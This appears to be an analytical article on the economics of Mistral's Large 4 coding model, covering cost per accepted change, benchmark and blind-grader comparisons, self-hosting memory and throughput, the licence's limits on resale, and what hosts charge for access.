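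On the larger jobs, a much more expensive model can cost less per accepted change. If acceptance rates were proportional to the FrontierCode 2.0 scores, a team would accept 2.3 times as many changes from Opus 5.5 as from Large 4. If each attempt took 15 minutes to review and Large 4 used 98 cents of tokens per attempt, Opus would cost less per accepted change as long as its tokens cost less than about $22 per attempt. Changes of this size probably take longer than 15 minutes to review, which would raise that limit.

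Cognition also plotted scores against the average API cost of an attempt. All the models it names on the cost-quality frontier are closed, with Opus 5.5 at the expensive end and Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end. The post came out two days before the weights of Large 4, so it doesn't establish where Large 4 would fall on the plot. Still, given these results, a buyer who is considering an open-weight model only to save money should also test the small closed ones.

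### What graders preferred

Mistral also published comparisons by Surge Code, in which graders saw two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which.

| Large 4 against | Graders preferred Large 4 | Graders preferred the other model | Prompts needed to rule out an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 36% | about 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 36% | about 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 44% | about 270 |
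| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 78% | about 13 |

The last column shows how many prompts each comparison would need for its result to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. Neither the chart nor its caption gives the number of prompts actually used. The results against GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Opus 5.5 would be significant even in a fairly small study, but the lead over DeepSeek would need a few hundred prompts.

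Mistral probably commissioned the comparison, though it does not say so alongside the results. In an earlier comparison that Mistral ran with Surge AI, professional annotators gave the preview 3.74 out of 5, ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59) but behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22). Maier notes that many of the favourable figures for Large 4 come from Mistral or from evaluations it commissioned. A blind design keeps graders from favouring a brand, but the choice of prompts and rivals can still favour one model. A company can also choose which results to publish, though the published results here include a heavy loss to Opus 5.5.

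A win rate can't replace the acceptance rate in the cost formula. Graders choose the better of two answers even if they would reject both, or accept both. Suppose they always prefer an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one and otherwise choose at random. Then

**win rate = 50% + half the difference between the two acceptance rates**

Under this rule, 64% would mean that Large 4's acceptance rate is 28 points higher than GLM-5.3's. That is hard to believe, because the two models are 2 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0 and 1 point apart, in the other direction, on the Coding Agent Index. More plausibly, graders often preferred the clearer or tidier of two answers of the same standard. Clear code may shorten the review, and each minute saved is worth about as much as Large 4's whole token bill for the task, but the comparison did not measure review time.

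Surge's coding benchmark, sudo L7, points in the same direction. Its 60 tasks require an agent to choose designs, notice hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not ship. On the results page that also lists Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests, Large 4 scores 13.9%, Kimi K3 12.2%, GLM-5.3 9.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 45.6%. These percentages are consistent with three attempts per task, which would give Large 4 25 successes out of 180 and GLM-5.3 17. A gap of eight successes is too small to be sure that the two models differ.

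The tests make it fairly likely that Large 4's code is at least as good as GLM-5.3's, which strengthens the case for switching from GLM-5.3 to save money. The evidence that Large 4 compares as well with DeepSeek's model is weaker. Mistral's charts for FrontierCode and the Surge comparison also omit the "1017" that marks DeepSeek's October checkpoint on other charts in the same announcement, so both results may be for the older weights. Opus 5.5 is far ahead of all of them on every measure.

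### Reports from use

Large 4 is too new to have many records of real work, which would be better evidence than any benchmark. Mistral's chief revenue officer said that systems using the model were still being built and that business measurements would take longer. One early adopter, according to Maier, is Open Math OS, a workspace where mathematicians and AI agents share projects, which has added Large 4 to its models for approved teams. This shows that the operators found the model worth offering, but it doesn't show how often users keep the model's work.

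A less favourable report from early December, *Mistral Vibe Coding Agent Review* (Ganglani, 2026), describes how a developer named Joeri spent a week giving the same tasks to Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, and to Claude Code. He found the two about equal in chat, but found Vibe worse on most non-trivial coding tasks. He blamed the models rather than how much code Vibe could take in.

Joeri's report may not be about Large 4. Vibe offers a choice of models, and the review does not specify which one he used, although Mistral's demonstration uses Large 4. He also changed both the model and the harness at once. Ganglani notes that Vibe has no subagents (helpers that take on part of an agent's job) and no mode for planning before it edits, which may account for some of the difference.

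Customer quotations have a different weakness, which is that the seller chooses them. In Mistral's announcement, the consultancy Booz Allen reports that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code, at an attractive cost. The measure was recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds. Recall ignores false alarms, and checking those can be most of the cost of using such a tool. Two models that each found 8 out of 10 real flaws would have the same recall, even if one raised 8 false alarms and the other 72. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each report, the checking would cost $30 per real flaw with the first model and $150 with the second.

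An anecdote or quotation can reveal a problem to test for, such as an agent that loses track of a long task. It can't establish an acceptance rate, because readers don't know how many attempts failed, how hard the tasks were or how long someone spent correcting the results. For its own tasks, a team can record the token bill for each attempt, the minutes spent on review, whether the change was merged and whether it was later undone.

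Even a careful trial can detect only large differences in acceptance rate. When rates are near 50%, a team needs about 100 tasks per model to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and nearly 1,600 to detect a 5-point one. Trials of this size can show whether Opus 5.5 is worth its price on the team's own code. An advantage of two or three points would make Large 4 as cheap as DeepSeek per accepted change, but detecting it would take at least several thousand tasks. Most teams will therefore have to choose between those two by other criteria, such as review time, speed or where the model runs.

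## What it costs to run the weights, and who may sell access to them

A company that downloads Large 4 pays for machines by the hour rather than by the token, so its cost per task depends on how much work the machines do each hour. For most companies, the API is far cheaper. Companies can run the model internally without Mistral's permission, but they need permission to sell access to it, which limits the competition that usually lowers the price of open-weight models.

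### Memory and machines

The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For 1.05 trillion parameters, that is 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits and 525 gigabytes at 4 bits. Mistral publishes 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions, and Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts the files at 1.06 terabytes and 610 gigabytes. The 4-bit file is larger than calculated because Mistral compresses only the experts to 4 bits. NVFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 values, which brings the average for those weights to 4.5 bits. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists.

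The server also needs memory for each session's context. The table shows how much memory common eight-GPU servers have left for this, using the versions listed as verified in the guides for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models. It assumes the software can use up to 85% of each GPU's memory, as in the official example in CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026).

| Server with eight GPUs | Total memory | Verified version | Left per GPU for context and overhead |
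|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,128 GB | 8-bit, on two servers | 51 GB |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,440 GB | 4-bit | 71 GB |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,100 GB | 8-bit | 86 GB |
| AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | 8-bit | 107 GB |

Eight H200s can just hold the 8-bit weights, but they would have almost no memory left to process requests. The smallest setup in SGLang's documentation is eight B300s for the 8-bit version or four GB300s for the 4-bit one, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026). The previous model needs less GPU memory. Its 8-bit version needs one H200 server and its 4-bit version four B200s, according to vLLM's guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

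The official example for the 4-bit version limits each session to 131,072 tokens of context and the server to 16 sessions at a time. The agent in the 50-turn example would reach the context limit after about 61 turns. A Coding Agent Index task of average length would bring its context to 184,000 tokens. The operator would have to shorten the conversation, or raise the limit and probably serve fewer sessions at a time.

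Smaller versions run on much cheaper machines. Unsloth offers a 233-gigabyte version that fits on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. This version's top choice for the next token matches the original model's 90.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for Unsloth's 605-gigabyte version. Over the 25,000 output tokens of the 50-turn run, the 233-gigabyte version would differ from the original about 2,350 times and the 605-gigabyte version about 550 times, though a different token is not necessarily a worse one. It makes sense to test the 233-gigabyte version on whole coding tasks before choosing it.

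### From an hourly price to a cost per task

The basic formula is

**cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost / millions of tokens served per hour**

A machine that costs $40 an hour must serve 100 million tokens an hour, including cached ones, to match Artificial Analysis's blended API price of $0.40 per million tokens. That is about 28,000 tokens per second, day and night. It would have to serve more for coding agents, because most of their tokens come from the cache and are cheap to buy. With 95% cached input, 4% fresh input and 1% output, Mistral charges 11.6 cents per million tokens, so the machine would have to serve about 346 million an hour.

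Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-GPU server must produce about 17,000 output tokens per second around the clock to match Mistral's price for output tokens, which implies that the server rents for about $129 an hour. The calculation leaves out the input tokens that an API customer also pays for. With the mix above, each million output tokens comes with 99 million input tokens, and Mistral charges $11.55 for them together. Counting the input lowers the break-even point to about 3,100 output tokens per second.

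Even that is far above what imec measured with coding agents. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (aistack, 2026) reports that imec's benchmarking project gave 64 coding tasks to several self-hosted models. GLM-5.2 produced 170 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous sessions on eight B200s. Kimi K3 produced 122 on eight B300s, which cost about 20% more. These figures must count only output tokens, because at GLM-5.2's median of 26 minutes per task, 170 tokens per second across 16 sessions comes to about 17,000 tokens per task, far fewer than an agent reads.

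aistack did not test Large 4, so the next table borrows GLM-5.2's throughput. It also assumes that a coding task takes 85,000 output tokens, or 1% of Large 4's average of 8.5 million. The machine then completes 7.2 tasks an hour when fully loaded. Mistral's API price for the same task is 98 cents.

| Machine cost per hour | Cost per task, always busy | Cost per task, 20% busy | Output tokens per second needed to match the API, always busy |
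|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (illustration) | $5.56 | $27.78 | 960 |
| $57.92 (sixteen H200s) | $8.04 | $40.22 | 1,390 |
| $129 (implied by Digital Matters) | $17.92 | $89.58 | 3,100 |

The H200 price of $3.62 an hour comes from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), which lists the 8 October marketplace rates of Massed Compute, a GPU rental company. The price is for an H200 NVL, a card made for ordinary servers. A server with eight tightly linked GPUs may cost more per GPU.

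These estimates could be far too high, because throughput depends heavily on the setup. The cloud company Vultr reached about 124,000 tokens per second on eight B200s, but with a model small enough for eight copies to fit on one server. That server did 1.65 times as much work per dollar at 4 bits as at 8 bits. Large 4 would probably fall between Vultr's results and aistack's. To match Mistral's price, a $40 machine would need to sustain 5.7 times the throughput that aistack measured, around the clock.

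### Why a large host pays less per token

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the weights used for that token from its memory. Batching, which means generating tokens for several sessions at once, lets the sessions share each read. In a dense model, where every token uses all the weights, a batch of sixteen sessions requires reading about as much weight data as a single session.

Large 4 gains less from small batches because different tokens go to different experts. If the router picked 4 of the 128 experts at random for each token, the share of experts that the server reads for a batch of b tokens would be

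**share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 4/128)^b**

| Sessions writing at once | Experts read in each layer | Expert reading per token, compared with one session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100% |
| 16 | 40% | 80% |
| 64 | 87% | 43% |
| 256 | nearly all | 13% |
| 1,024 | all | 3% |

Running sixteen sessions together therefore saves only a fifth of the reading of expert weights, while running a thousand saves nearly all of it. Real routers don't choose experts at random, and sharing the parts of the model that every token uses saves reading from the second session on. Still, the table helps explain why a team of a few dozen developers can't bring its costs close to those of a company that serves thousands of customers from the same weights.

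A large host also has fewer idle hours. A company has to buy or rent enough capacity for its busiest hour, and its developers mostly work at the same time of day. Forty working hours are 24% of a week. aistack cites published utilisation figures of 15% to 22% for GPUs that serve internal developer tools, and considers 25% to 35% generous even for a well-run system. At 20% utilisation, every task costs five times as much as on a machine that is always busy. Agents that work through bug reports or routine updates overnight can use some of the idle time at little extra cost.

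Caching matters as much to a self-hoster as to an API customer. With the mix above, the server processes 340,000 fresh input tokens per task. Without a cache, it would process 8.4 million, about 25 times as many. To get the benefit, the server has to keep a session's context in memory while the agent waits for its tests to finish, which leaves less memory for other sessions.

### What fewer tokens are worth on a fixed machine

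When an agent uses fewer tokens, an API customer's bill falls the same month, while a self-hoster pays the same for the machine but gets more capacity. If Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens of every kind than another model and was otherwise as fast to run, the same machine could complete 1.9 times as many tasks. The extra capacity saves money only if the company has enough work to fill it or can use fewer machines.

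Waiting times can improve much more than capacity. Suppose that tasks arrive at random and share the machine evenly. The average time to finish one is then

**average time = 1 / (tasks the machine can do per hour − tasks that arrive per hour)**

A machine that can do 10 tasks an hour and receives 8 takes 30 minutes per task on average, including time in the queue. If each task uses 47% fewer tokens, the machine can do almost 19 an hour, and the average falls to 5.5 minutes. The real gain would be smaller, since one agent can't use a whole machine and also has to wait for tests and other tools. But using fewer tokens saves far more time on a busy machine than on one that is mostly idle.

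### The licence

Mistral publishes the weights under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which is based on the permissive MIT licence. Anyone may use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, including for profit, as long as they include the licence notice with any copy. However, companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of the model.

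According to KIberblick, a company is selling a model as a service if outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have significant control over the inputs, the settings or the training data. This excludes products that use Large 4 for particular built-in functions, and services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs. A bank that runs Large 4 for its own developers therefore needs no further licence, while a cloud company that sells tokens from it does.

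Products between those two cases are harder to judge. A coding assistant that lets customers type any prompt might give them "meaningful control over the inputs", but the licence does not define where such control begins. A company that plans to sell such a product using its own copy of Large 4 should ask Mistral first.

The terms are stricter than those of the previous model, which Mistral released under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenRouter's *Mistral Large 3 2512* (2025). Mistral's rule applies to hosts of any size, while Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require a separate agreement only from groups with more than $20 million in revenue. Unlike Mistral, Moonshot requires very large products to display the model's name.

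### Who sells Large 4, and at what price

When any company may host a model, buyers can compare offers. In mid-2026, about fifteen companies served GLM-5.2, which has a plain MIT licence, and the most expensive charged 2.4 times as much as the cheapest. If Mistral's price were at the top of a range that wide, a coding task that costs 98 cents through Mistral would cost 41 cents through the cheapest host. Mistral can prevent this by refusing to license the host or by charging so much for the licence that the host can't undercut the official API.

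Few companies seem to offer Large 4 so far. On 7 October, during the preview, ModelIndex.ai listed Mistral as the only provider. On 30 October, the day after the weights came out, KIberblick reported that the model was available through OpenRouter, an NVIDIA endpoint and Microsoft Foundry, but gave prices only for Mistral's own API. OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies' servers, so its listing alone does not add another provider.

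French cloud companies are obvious candidates to sell access to Large 4. Journal du Net's *OVH, Scaleway, Mistral... Comparatif des inférenceurs souverains d'IA* (2026) compared four French services on 20 November and found that Scaleway, OVHcloud and Cloud Temple serve open-weight models from Mistral. It lists only model families, so it doesn't establish that any of the three serves Large 4.

Scaleway and Mistral support prompt caching, while OVHcloud and Cloud Temple do not. This matters for agents because a host that charged Mistral's rates without a cache discount would bill $6.07 for a coding task instead of 98 cents. To match Mistral's total at the same output rate, the host would have to charge about 10 cents per million tokens for all input, a seventh of Mistral's rate for uncached input.

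Self-hosting puts little pressure on Mistral's price. At the throughput that aistack measured, Mistral could charge five times as much before a fully loaded $40 machine became cheaper. Rival models limit the price more, because switching to DeepSeek's model takes far less effort than building a server room. Mistral itself sells access to models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, as Journal du Net notes, so some customers could switch without changing suppliers.

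### Reasons to self-host that don't depend on price

The most common reason is control over data. Whoever runs the weights decides where the data goes, as Maier puts it, and some companies can't send source code to an outside service. In Mistral's announcement, Booz Allen mentions clients with strict rules on where their data may be kept, and also values being able to adapt the model to its own work. A company that has the weights can train the model further on its own code and keep the result private.

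Another reason is that nobody can withdraw the model. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that companies can build security systems on open weights without fearing that the model will disappear. Mistral (2025) introduced Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and marked it as deprecated on 31 October 2026, advising customers to use Large 4 for new projects. A company that had downloaded Large 3 can keep running it indefinitely.

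Suppose a small team runs 50 coding tasks on each of 260 working days and rents a machine at $40 an hour for ten hours a day. The machine costs $104,000 a year, while the same tasks would cost about $12,800 through the API. Keeping the data in-house thus costs about $91,000 more a year, before staff costs. A half-time engineer at $60 an hour would add $62,400. If the team has to keep the machine running day and night because it can't count on finding one free each morning, the rent alone rises to about $350,000.

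Self-hosters spend some of that staff time installing updates, which API customers don't have to do. For example, Mistral says Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to improve the safeguards in the coming months. Self-hosters will benefit only if they install the new versions.

A company may be able to meet some of its requirements without running its own machines. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, published in August, introduced a priority tier for customers who need reliable capacity and endpoints that process requests in a chosen region. The endpoints may satisfy a rule that data must stay in Europe. Neither service helps a company whose code may not leave its own network, or protects against the withdrawal of a model.

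### Do Mistral's rates cover its costs?

Mistral has not published what it costs to serve Large 4, and estimates based on the available evidence vary widely. At $5 per GPU-hour, aistack's throughput implies a cost of $65 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input. Mistral earns $11.55 for the same input and output, so it would lose money on every task if its servers performed no better.

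They almost certainly do. NVIDIA reports that Large 3 exceeded 5 million tokens per second per megawatt on its GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs. At that rate, a megawatt-hour produces 18 billion tokens. If electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour, the power for a million tokens costs less than a cent. If a megawatt supplies about 500 GPUs, renting them at $5 an hour each would add 14 cents per million tokens.

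NVIDIA's figure is a seller's best case for a smaller model, and long coding sessions run more slowly than the short requests common in such tests. Artificial Analysis also measured Mistral serving Large 4 at a fast 161 tokens per second, and faster replies generally mean smaller batches. But $11.55 is 77 times 15 cents, which leaves room for much worse performance. Mistral has suitable hardware, since it trained the model on 3,800 GPUs of the same generation in its own data centres.

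Large 4 uses about three times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. As a rough check, the table multiplies two sellers' prices for DeepSeek's model by that ratio.

| Dollars per million tokens | Cached input | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's off-peak rates, scaled up | 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| Mistral's rates for Large 4 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Baseten's rates, scaled up | 0.09 | 0.92 | 3.68 |

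Mistral's rates fall between the two for every kind of token. Baseten did not develop the model and has little reason to sell it at a loss, so its prices probably cover its costs. Mistral charges less than Baseten would on this scale, which suggests Mistral's margin is not unusually large. The comparison ignores total model size and the memory needed for context, both of which affect costs.

The API rates probably cover the cost of serving the model, but it is much less certain that they also cover the cost of developing it. At $5 per GPU-hour, training on 3,800 GPUs costs about $14 million a month. If Mistral kept half of the 98 cents it charges for a coding task, it would have to sell 28 million tasks to pay for one month of training.
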